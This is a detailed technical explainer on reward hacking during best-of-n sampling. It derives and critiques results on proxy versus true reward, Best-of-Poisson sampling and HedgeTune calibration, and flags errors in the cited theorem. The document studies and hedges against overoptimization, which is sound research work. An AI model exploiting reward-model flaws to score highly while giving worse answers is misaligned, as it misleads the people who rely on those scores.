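# Reward hacking at inference time: overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and hedging against it

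## Choosing the best of several answers with an imperfect score

A language model can give better answers without further training if one draws several answers from it, scores them automatically and returns the one with the highest score. But when the score is imperfect, stricter selection past some point keeps raising the score while the real quality of the returned answers falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, where "inference time" is the stage at which a finished model answers questions. They prove that for a broad class of selection methods, real quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stricter. They also offer Best-of-Poisson, a new sampling method, and HedgeTune, a calibration procedure for stopping at the peak.

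### Reward models, proxy reward and true reward

The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a question and an answer and outputs one number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to build one. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question. Engineers then take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the network until its scores predict the annotators' choices. Under the usual statistical model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

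The *proxy reward* is the score used to select an answer. The *true reward*, or gold reward, is the quality the developers want, such as correctness, helpfulness or safety. The two differ because human labels are scarce and these qualities are hard to quantify. To measure true reward, experimenters generally use a stronger reward model as a stand-in or, when a question has a known solution, check the answer.

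### Two ways to select

The *reference model* is the language model that supplies the candidate answers. Best-of-n sampling (BoN) works as follows:

1. Draw n answers to the question from the reference model, independently of one another.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the reference model, and a larger n makes the selection stricter. The method is crude but effective. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, even n = 4 significantly improved human preference ratings.

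BoN always takes the top scorer, and n moves only in whole steps. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proposed a gentler version, soft best-of-n (SBoN):

1. Draw n answers from the reference model, as before.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Give each answer the weight e^(λ × proxy reward), and divide by the sum of the weights to get a probability.
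4. Return one answer at random according to these probabilities.

The parameter λ controls how strongly the proxy rewards affect the choice. For four candidates with proxy rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, each has a 25% chance of being chosen at λ = 0, which is equivalent to drawing a single answer from the reference model. At λ = 5, the chances are about 2%, 10%, 16% and 72%. As λ goes to infinity, the top candidate's chance approaches 100%, and SBoN becomes BoN. This definition of λ follows Khalaf and colleagues. The original paper uses λ for the inverse quantity, a temperature, so a smaller λ there favors the highest-scoring candidate more strongly.

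### How far selection moves the model

Selection changes the probability of each possible answer, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of that change. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after selection and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the answers that selection returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. If someone keeps drawing until an answer lands in the top tenth by proxy reward, every answer in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30.

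For BoN there is a simple formula. Rank the reference model's answers by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and let u be an answer's place on that scale, its proxy percentile. One random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n candidates fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

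KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 0.64 for n = 4, 1.57 for n = 12 and 3.62 for n = 100. The divergence grows slowly, by at most about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, BoN returns the better answer every time, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n candidates are unlikely to include duplicates, as is usual with long free text.

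### The best trade-off and why one cannot generate from it

A small KL divergence is desirable because it suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities. Many methods of fitting a model to human preferences therefore share one objective: choose the distribution of answers that maximizes

expected proxy reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the reference model.

A small λ makes departures from the reference model expensive and a large λ makes them cheap. The solution is known exactly. It is the *tilted distribution*, in which the probability of each answer x is

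π_ref(x) × e^(λ × proxy reward of x) / Z(λ),

where π_ref(x) is the answer's probability under the reference model and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. No other distribution achieves more proxy reward at the same KL divergence.

Sampling directly from the tilted distribution is difficult because Z(λ) sums over every answer the model could write. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picking the next token from the tilted distribution would require adding up the weights of all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. The practical approach is to draw whole answers from the reference model and select among them. If the proxy reward has a known ceiling, accepting each draw with probability e^(λ × (proxy reward − ceiling)) and stopping at the first acceptance gives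 an exact sample from the tilted distribution. But the number of draws is random and can become very large when few answers score near the ceiling.

SBoN approximates the tilted distribution with a fixed number of draws. Verdun and colleagues proved that, for proxy rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and SBoN is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, with λ as in the steps above. At λ = 2 this bound is 1.38/n, so ten candidates bring the divergence below 0.14. At λ = 10 it is roughly 5,500/n, which is too loose to be useful until n reaches the thousands.

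### The winner's curse

All of this concerns the proxy reward. The effect of selection on the true reward depends on the scorer's errors, as it does in an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions of every kind. In its simplest case there are three options, each worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The effect weakens when the options differ in value, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. A correction to the paper (Smith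 and Winkler, 2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and at 0.07 when they lie three units apart.

More candidates make the winner's curse worse. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the highest of four such errors averages 1.03 and the highest of sixteen averages 1.77. Now suppose that true reward and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of one, and that the proxy reward is their sum. With four candidates, the winner has an average proxy reward of 1.46 and an average true reward of 0.73. With sixteen, the figures are 2.50 and 1.25, and with a hundred, 3.55 and 1.77. On average, error makes up half of the winner's proxy reward at every n, so the overstatement grows in proportion to the proxy reward.

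Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. The error comes from the test being small rather than from a reward model, but the arithmetic is the same. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

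Reward hacking in BoN results from search and does not require a model that learns or intends to cheat. The weights of the reference model and the reward model stay fixed, and every candidate is an answer the reference model could have given without BoN. Raising n adds more candidates, including more that the reward model overrates, and selecting by score favors those.

In the numerical example, however, the true reward keeps rising with n, only more slowly than the proxy reward. Khalaf and colleagues attribute the rise and collapse of true reward to the winner's curse, which is a little imprecise. The curse explains why the chosen answer is worse than its score suggests, but the true reward declines only if the errors follow a different pattern from those in the example. Researchers first found such declines in experiments.

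### The measurements of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Researchers had often seen models get worse under too much optimization against a reward model, but measuring this carefully would have taken a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of answers, always labeling the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers by proxy reward and recorded how the gold score changed.

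The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold score under BoN, counted from the reference model's average, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The square root is a natural scale. The highest of n normal draws grows like √(2 ln n), a classical fact that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its own analysis of BoN, while the KL divergence grows like ln n, so a normally distributed score rises roughly in proportion to d. In the formula, α is the initial gain in true reward per unit of d, and β sets how fast further selection eats into that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would lie at a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 candidates, and by d = 4 the whole gain would be gone.

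Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and the prediction held. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count, so one could predict the peak for an untested size. β fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models withstood more selection. The size of the model writing the answers mattered much less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

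One of their examples shows how the scores can change on a single question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though. At n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than the sponge's.

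Gao and colleagues reasoned, much as the numerical example above suggests, that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would have to keep rising with the proxy. They therefore attributed the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps, and strict selection then picks those answers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

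The design is limited, as its inventors acknowledged, because a gold model is not a person and the experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators mark as better and what people want. It has still become the standard one, and Khalaf and colleagues use it with a dataset that Coste and colleagues built on the same plan. The most recent large repetition, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It also examines how the peak depends on the amount of training data, which the original left open. For proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues searched for the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy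 a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, more preference data raises the peak, but each further increase of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data again.

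## When true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues fitted their one-peaked curve to measurements. Khalaf and colleagues tried to derive its shape, for any reward model, from how best-of-n sampling selects responses. Their theorem is false as stated, but a narrower version holds and explains why true reward rises and then falls.

### From answers to percentiles

A language model can write too many answers to analyze individually, so Khalaf and colleagues represent each answer by its proxy percentile u, its rank by proxy reward among the reference model's answers. The percentile preserves the order of the scores, which is all that BoN uses. Doubling every proxy reward, for example, would not change which answer is selected.

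The KL formula for BoN also uses this percentile scale. The winner's percentile lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 10, half of all winners come from the top 6.7% of the reference model's answers, and at n = 100, half come from the top 0.7%.

The *true-reward curve* r(u) is the average true reward of the answers at percentile u. Answers with the same proxy reward are equally likely to win, so only their average matters. The expected true reward under BoN is then

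f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The reward model's flaws affect only r(u), and the strictness of selection affects only n·uⁿ⁻¹. With a perfect reward model, r(u) rises all the way to u = 1. Wherever r(u) falls, the reward model ranks worse answers above better ones.

### The definition and the theorem

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any method with a strength parameter θ, such as n in BoN, where a higher θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that every higher θ gives a lower expected true reward than θ†. The *hacking threshold* is the value at which this decline begins. They write it as the largest θ† that meets the condition, which must be a slip, because once the true reward is falling steadily, every later value meets the condition too. The peak is the smallest such value.

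Their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- A higher θ favors higher percentiles, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u. Going from n = 4 to n = 8 multiplies the density by 2u⁴, which is 0.125 at u = 0.5, 1.31 at u = 0.9 and 2 at u = 1.
- The relative rate at which the density changes as θ grows also increases with u. For BoN this rate is 1/n + ln u. At n = 10, answers below the percentile 0.905 are losing probability and answers above it are gaining.
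- The true reward is bounded, meaning that it cannot go beyond some fixed lower and upper limits.

Under these conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. BoN meets the first two conditions, and so does Best-of-Poisson (BoP), a variant in which n is random. The paper does not check them for soft best-of-n. This wording of the result dates from June 2025. In their NeurIPS slides, Khalaf and colleagues give an informal version for every "greedy" method, one that becomes more likely to choose a high-scoring answer as θ grows. This version places no condition on the true reward.

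At most one turning point leaves four possible patterns, which the paper assigns according to the slope of r(u) at its two ends:

| Regime | Expected true reward as selection gets stricter | Slope of r at u = 0 | Slope of r at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | positive or zero | positive or zero |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
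| Immediate decline | falls throughout | negative or zero | negative or zero |

In neural network research, "grokking" means that a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples.

### An example with one peak

Take the curve r(u) = u¹²(1 − u)/C, where C ≈ 0.0294 makes its highest value 1. True reward is close to zero for the lower half of the ranking, climbs to its maximum at u = 12/13 (about 0.92) and drops to zero at the very top. The integral for the expected true reward has a simple solution:

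f(n) = n / (C(n + 12)(n + 13)).

This gives an expected true reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at both n = 12 and n = 13, and 0.27 at n = 100. The hacking threshold is n = 12 or 13, at a KL divergence of about 1.6. The winner's average proxy percentile, n/(n + 1), climbs from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.99 at n = 100, so the decline in true reward would not show in the proxy. At n = 156 the expected true reward falls back to exactly its value at n = 1, and with more candidates it is lower than with one.

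### An example with two turning points

Now let the true reward be 1 for percentiles from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.99 to 1, and 0 everywhere else. This curve is bounded, as the theorem requires. The winner falls between two percentiles a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so

f(n) = 0.7ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Expected true reward is 0.21 at n = 1, 0.26 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 100. It rises, falls and rises again, which makes two turning points where the theorem allows only one. The sudden jumps in the curve don't cause this, since rounding them off slightly would barely change these numbers. Someone who stopped at the first peak would get 0.26 and miss the much larger gain at larger n.

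Averaging over questions can naturally produce such a curve. Suppose that on half of the questions the good answers lie between the 50th and 70th percentiles, and on the other half they fill the top 1%. The curve for each question has at most one turning point, but the average over all questions, which is half of f(n) above, has two.

### The error in the proof

The proof starts from the slope of the expected true reward,

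f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · (1/n + ln u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Adding a constant to the true reward changes nothing important, so we can assume that r(u) is never negative. Then r(u)(1/n + ln u) changes sign at most once as u increases, from negative to positive. Khalaf and colleagues next apply a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. If a fixed function changes sign once and is averaged with weights that shift steadily toward higher u, the average changes sign at most once as the weights shift.

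But Karlin's theorem requires a fixed function, and the function here contains n. Its sign changes at u = e^(−1/n), which moves from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.99 at n = 100. The proof, if valid, would also rule out reward hacking. Under Karlin's theorem, if the average changes sign, it does so in the same order as the function. The slope f′(n) could then go only from minus to plus, so true reward could fall and then rise but never rise and then fall.

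### A version that holds

The conclusion becomes true with one more condition, on the true-reward curve itself: if r(u) rises once and then falls, the expected true reward under BoN or BoP has at most one peak and no trough. The proof for BoN is short. Integration by parts turns the slope into

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · |ln u| · uⁿ du,

where r′(u) is the slope of the true-reward curve. Let a be the percentile at which r peaks, and divide the integral by aⁿ. That is a positive number, so the sign stays the same, and uⁿ becomes (u/a)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks for percentiles below a, where r is rising, and grows for percentiles above a, where r is falling. The positive part of the integral therefore gets smaller and the negative part gets larger. Once the total is negative it stays negative, so f can turn only once, from rising to falling. For BoP one replaces |ln u|·uⁿ by u(1 − u)e^(−μ(1−u)),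 where μ is the mean of the Poisson distribution, and the same argument works.

In this form n appears only in the weights, so Karlin's theorem does apply. The theorem gives a more general rule for BoN, that f(n) has at most as many turning points as r(u). The curve in the second example goes up, down and up again, and so does its expected true reward.

Whether the extra condition holds depends on the reward model and can only be tested with data. The condition is plausible for a reward model that is roughly accurate over most of its range but inaccurate at the top. It is less safe to assume for an average over very different kinds of questions, as the second example illustrates.

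### Telling the regimes apart

The slope of r(u) at u = 1 determines whether the expected true reward rises or falls at large n. As n grows, the factor uⁿ shrinks the contribution of everything except the percentiles just below 1, and f′(n) approaches r′(1)/(n + 1)². The expected true reward therefore eventually falls if the curve slopes down at the top and eventually rises if it slopes up, whatever the curve does elsewhere. If the slope is exactly zero, it doesn't determine the direction.

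The slope at u = 0 has no such meaning. It would matter if n could shrink toward zero, since selection would then favor the lowest-scoring answers, but BoN starts at n = 1, where every percentile counts equally. The effect of the first step depends on the whole curve:

f(2) − f(1) = ∫₀¹ r(u)(2u − 1) du,

which is twice the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile. A second candidate helps if the two are positively correlated and hurts if they are negatively correlated.

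As a result, the paper's table can miss an initial gain or predict one that doesn't occur. The curve u¹²(1 − u)/C has slope zero at u = 0 and a negative slope at u = 1, which the table lists as immediate decline, but the expected true reward more than triples before it falls. Now let r(u) rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 at u = 0.2 and then fall in a straight line to 0 at u = 1. The slope is positive at u = 0 and negative at u = 1, so the table predicts reward hacking, with an initial gain. But the expected true reward falls from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.40 at n = 2 and 0.31 at n = 3, and it never recovers.

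For a curve that has a single peak and slopes downward at its upper end, the sign of the correlation determines whether BoN helps at all. If the correlation is positive, BoN first helps and then hurts. If it is negative, one answer drawn at random is better than any selection.

### What is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", and their abstract describes the rise and fall of true reward as an inevitable property of a broad class of methods. That claim would be too strong even if the theorem held as stated, because steady improvement is one of the four outcomes the theorem allows.

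If true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated over all answers, and the true-reward curve r(u) slopes down at the very top, then BoN must first improve the answers and eventually make them worse as n grows. This holds whatever the curve's shape in between, and if r(u) has a single peak, there is only one turning point. The eventual decline comes from a flaw at the top of the reward model's ranking combined with a large enough n.

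The n at which true reward starts to fall depends on how large a share of answers the reward model misjudges. If it goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of answers, ten candidates include at least one of these about 1% of the time, and a thousand candidates about 63% of the time. Small values of n can therefore be safe even with a reward model that would fail badly under heavy selection. As n grows, the expected true reward f(n) approaches r(1), the true reward of the highest-scoring answers, provided the curve r has no jump at the top. A bounded true reward must level off there, whereas the formula of Gao and colleagues keeps falling without limit. Their formula can describe the peak and the first part of the decline, but not extreme n.

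### Heavy-tailed errors

True reward can rise and then fall even if the reward model's errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. Whether it falls in that case depends on how common extreme errors are. Errors have heavy tails if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than exponentially with its size.

Suppose half of the answers are good, with true reward 1, and half are bad, with true reward 0. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. If p is the density of the error, an answer with proxy reward s is good with probability p(s − 1)/(p(s − 1) + p(s)). Three standard error distributions, each in its basic form with scale 1, give very different results:

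| Proxy reward | Normal error (light tails) | Laplace error (exponential tails) | Cauchy error (heavy tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

With normal errors, a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer, because an error of 10 is vastly less likely than an error of 9. With Cauchy errors the two are almost equally likely, so a score of 10 indicates a huge error and is little evidence about the answer's quality. At the top of the ranking, r(u) falls back to 0.5, the reference model's average. The share of good answers under BoN is 50% at n = 1, 57% at n = 2 and 52% at n = 100. As n grows further, the proxy reward rises without limit but the share falls back toward 50%, so the entire gain in quality disappears. Researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. It can also happen in training, and Khalaf and colleagues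 cite a demonstration that a KL penalty does not prevent it during fine-tuning when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed errors protect against a fall in true reward only if they are independent of answer quality. A reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on the answers that strict selection favors. True reward can then fall as selection gets stricter, however light the tails are.

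### Rare good answers

The best achievable result also depends on the reference model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze BoN in terms of *coverage*, which is roughly how much probability the reference model gives to high-quality answers. They prove that BoN with an ideal n can perform optimally if coverage meets a strict condition. Under more realistic coverage conditions, BoN lacks such tight guarantees and suffers from reward hacking when n is large. This last result must describe what an imperfect reward model can cause, not what it always causes, because more candidates always help if true reward keeps rising up to the highest reward-model scores.

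The peak in true reward depends on coverage. Suppose the top 0.1% of the ranking consists of bad answers that the reward model overrates, with all the good answers directly below them. If good answers make up 10% of the reference model's output, the best choice is n = 44, and BoN then returns a good answer 95% of the time. If they make up only 0.1%, the best choice is about n = 690, and the success rate is 25%. Overrated answers are equally common in both cases, but when good answers are rare, finding one takes so many draws that an overrated answer is likely to turn up as well. Stopping at the hacking threshold avoids the decline beyond it, but the peak can still be low.

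## Best-of-Poisson sampling and HedgeTune calibration

Stopping at the peak of true reward requires a selection method with finely adjustable strength and a way to find the right setting. BoN can only be adjusted by changing n in whole steps, and the first steps are large. Its KL divergence rises from 0 at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2 and 0.43 at n = 3. Soft best-of-n can be adjusted smoothly, but it has two parameters, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues designed Best-of-Poisson (BoP) to give smooth control with a single parameter, and HedgeTune to choose the setting for any of the three methods.

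### Drawing a random number of answers

Best-of-Poisson (BoP) is best-of-n sampling with a random n. For each question, n is one plus a number drawn from the Poisson distribution with mean μ.

The Poisson distribution gives the number k a probability of e^(−μ)·μᵏ/k!. BoP adds one to k to guarantee at least one answer, so it draws μ + 1 answers on average. Since μ can be any positive number, the strength of selection can take any value too.

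The distribution of the winner's proxy percentile follows in two steps. The guaranteed answer falls below u with probability u. If there are k further answers, they all fall below u with probability uᵏ, and averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives e^(−μ(1−u)). The winner lies below u only if every answer does, which has probability

F(u) = u·e^(−μ(1−u)).

The slope of F is the density of the winner's percentile:

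q(u) = (1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1)).

From this density Khalaf and colleagues derive the mean percentile and the KL divergence from the reference model:

mean = 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ²

KL = ln(μ + 1) − 1 + e^(−(μ+1))·[Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)]/μ

Here Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in mathematical software. The last term of the KL formula quickly becomes negligible as μ grows, and BoP then behaves much like BoN with n = μ + 1. At an average of 100 answers, the KL divergence is 3.61 for BoP and 3.62 for BoN.

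### How close BoP comes to the best trade-off

The BoP density resembles that of the tilted distribution, which achieves the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence. At proxy-reward percentile u, the tilted density is proportional to e^(λu) and the BoP density is proportional to (1 + μu)e^(μu). The factor 1 + μu also rises with u, which adds some tilt, so the matching λ is somewhat larger than μ.

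At μ = 3 the mean percentile is 0.772. Four ways of reaching that mean compare as follows:

| Method | Setting | KL divergence | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | λ ≈ 4.08 | 0.4939 | no practical sampler |
| BoP | μ = 3 | 0.4946 | 4 |
| Random choice between n = 3 and n = 4 | n = 4 in 44% of cases | 0.513 | 3.44 |
| BoN | n ≈ 3.39, which is impossible | 0.516 | 3.39 |

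BoP needs at most about 0.0007 more KL divergence than the optimum. The first version of Khalaf and colleagues' paper gives a bound of 0.007 on this gap for all μ. This is probably an error in the exponent, because their own formula reaches a maximum of about 0.0007, between μ = 3 and μ = 4, and the axis of their graph ends near 0.001. The revised version appears to give a bound of 0.0008, which agrees with the direct calculation.

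BoP improves on BoN only slightly. Among whole values of n, BoN is furthest from the optimum at n = 3, where its excess is 0.023. The table also shows that smooth control does not require the Poisson distribution, since using a weighted coin to pick between two neighboring values of n also provides it. BoP's particular advantage is its lower KL divergence, but it needs more answers to reach the same mean percentile. With four answers per question, BoN reaches a mean percentile of 0.80 and BoP reaches 0.772.

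The near-optimality also depends on treating the percentile as the quantity to maximize. Khalaf and colleagues assume uniformly distributed proxy rewards, which one can always obtain by replacing scores with percentiles. This leaves the choices of BoN and BoP unchanged, but it changes the objective. Suppose instead that the goal is to maximize the average raw score, and that raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. BoP at μ = 3 then raises the average by 0.945. The tilted distribution achieves the same increase at a KL divergence of 0.446, which is 0.049 lower than BoP's. This gap is about 70 times as large as before, and it grows to about 0.47 at μ = 99.

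### What near-optimality leaves open

BoP is nearly optimal for the proxy reward, but this does not protect against reward hacking. When BoP and the tilted distribution have the same mean percentile, the gap between their KL divergences equals the KL divergence of BoP from the tilted distribution. A gap of 0.0007 means the two distributions are almost the same. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, their expected true rewards differ by less than 0.02 for any true-reward curve. BoP's expected true reward therefore rises and falls with that of the tilted distribution.

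This closeness is still useful because BoP lets an operator explore how true reward changes with selection strength by adjusting only μ. Khalaf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model toward the tilted distribution requires a new training run for every λ.

However, the compute used per question varies. At μ = 3, BoP draws a single answer for 5% of questions, with no selection, and eight or more for 3%. The standard deviation of the number of answers falls from 43% of the mean at μ = 3 to 10% at μ = 99. Because n is known before generation starts, BoP can generate all the answers in parallel.

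### How HedgeTune finds the peak

HedgeTune needs a pool of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward for each. Write θ for the parameter to be set (n, μ or λ) and p(u) for the density of the selected answer's percentile at that θ. For BoN and BoP the procedure is:

1. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile among the answers to the same question.
2. Pick a trial value of θ. For each answer in the pool, multiply the true reward by p(u) and by ψ(u), the relative rate at which p(u) changes as θ grows.
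3. Average these products. The result estimates the slope of expected true reward at θ.
4. Change θ until the slope is zero.
5. For BoN, round the result to a whole number.

The slope has this form because raising θ only moves probability between percentiles, from answers with negative ψ to answers with positive ψ. If the answers that gain probability have higher true reward on average, stricter selection helps. At the peak, the gains and losses in true reward cancel.

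Step 4 is ordinary root-finding. Bisection, for example, starts with a value of θ where the slope is positive and a larger one where it is negative, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. Ten rounds narrow a range of 1,000 to about one.

The conditions for BoN and BoP follow from their densities:

- **BoN:** ∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0
- **BoP:** ∫₀¹ r(u)·[u − 1 + u/(1 + μu)]·(1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)) du = 0

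SBoN has no comparably simple density, so Khalaf and colleagues work with batches of n answers. Within a batch, SBoN gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(λu). They compute the covariance between true reward and percentile under these probabilities and average it over many batches. This average must be zero at the peak.

For example, a batch might contain three answers with percentiles 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and true rewards 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. At λ = 0 the covariance is 0.03, so increasing λ raises the expected true reward. At λ = 5 the covariance is −0.017, because most of the probability has moved to the mediocre top answer and away from the good middle one. The covariance crosses zero near λ = 1.8, where the expected true reward is 0.43, compared with 0.40 at λ = 0 and 0.30 for always taking the top answer.

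In the first version, the main text gives a condition for SBoN that uses a plain covariance over all selected answers, while the appendix derives one that uses the average covariance within batches. The appendix is right, because with n = 1 there is nothing to choose from, so λ has no effect and the slope must be zero. The covariance within a batch of one is zero, but the plain covariance usually isn't. The printed pseudocode for SBoN also counts the probabilities twice, since it picks answers according to their probabilities and then multiplies by those probabilities again. The procedure in the appendix avoids this.

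### A worked example

For the curve r(u) = u¹²(1 − u)/C from the previous section, one can solve the BoN condition by hand. The slope of the expected true reward is

f′(n) = (156 − n²) / (C(n + 12)²(n + 13)²).

The slope is positive below √156 ≈ 12.49 and negative above it. HedgeTune rounds this to 12, which ties with 13 for the best result. The nearest whole number doesn't always give the better result, so the whole numbers on either side are worth comparing.

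For BoP, the same curve peaks at μ ≈ 12.4, an average of 13.4 answers, with an expected true reward of 0.667. This is slightly below BoN's 0.68, even though BoP has the better trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. Because BoP draws n at random, n is sometimes well below the best value and sometimes well above it, and both reduce true reward on this curve.

### When the root is not the peak

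A slope of zero can mark a trough as well as a peak. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem to rule out a second turning point. In the earlier counterexample to that theorem, the BoN condition has two roots, a small peak at n ≈ 2.2 and a trough at n ≈ 10.1, and neither is the best choice of n. Bisection between n = 5 and n = 100 would return the trough. Bisection between n = 1 and n = 100 could not start, because the slope is positive at both ends.

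Even with a single turning point, the root is a minimum if true reward falls first and then rises. There may also be no root. If true reward falls throughout, the best choice is n = 1, and if it rises throughout, the best choice is the largest n the compute budget allows. A safe implementation has to check that the slope changes from positive to negative at the root, and compare true reward there with true reward at both ends of the range.

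SBoN is even harder to calibrate. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend to it and report that simple density estimates made the search numerically unstable. If r(u) has a single peak, expected true reward within any one batch has at most one peak as λ grows. But different batches peak at different values of λ, so the average over batches can have several peaks. For small n there may again be no root, if even the strictest setting, λ → ∞, selects too weakly to reach the peak. In that case, plain BoN is the best available choice.

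SBoN is also harder to use because HedgeTune tunes λ for percentiles, whereas the original SBoN method applies it to raw scores. To use the tuned λ on a new question, one must convert the new scores to percentiles, which can only be estimated roughly from a batch of ten answers. BoN and BoP avoid this step because they depend only on the order of the scores.

### What calibration requires

HedgeTune does not need access to either model's weights, but it does need true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues present collecting them as a one-time step. Where answers cannot simply be checked, a language model acting as judge or a reward model too expensive for normal use can score the pool. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a later method that combines several models and reward models. The method has a similar requirement, since it tunes each component's weight on a small set of verifiable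 or gold-scored samples.

The calibration can be no better than the scores it uses. If the judge shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, HedgeTune finds the setting that maximizes the judge's score, which may be well past the one that maximizes real quality.

The pool must also contain enough answers near the top of the ranking. With 1,000 answers to a question and n = 500, half of the probability falls on the top one or two answers, so the estimated slope depends on a handful of true rewards. Averaging over many questions helps reduce this noise. The n that looks best on a small pool will also tend to look better than it is, because of the same winner's curse that affects the answers, so estimating the gain requires fresh questions.

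A setting that suits the calibration questions may suit others badly. In the earlier example of rare good answers, the best n was 44 for questions where good answers were common and about 690 where they were rare. Using n = 44 where good answers are rare lowers the chance that BoN returns one from 25% to 4%, and using n = 690 where they are common lowers it from 95% to 50%. Any single n for a mixture of the two is a compromise, and the best choice depends on the proportions. Replacing the reference model or the reward model also changes the true-reward curve, so "one-time" calibration lasts only as long as both models and the kind of questions stay the same.

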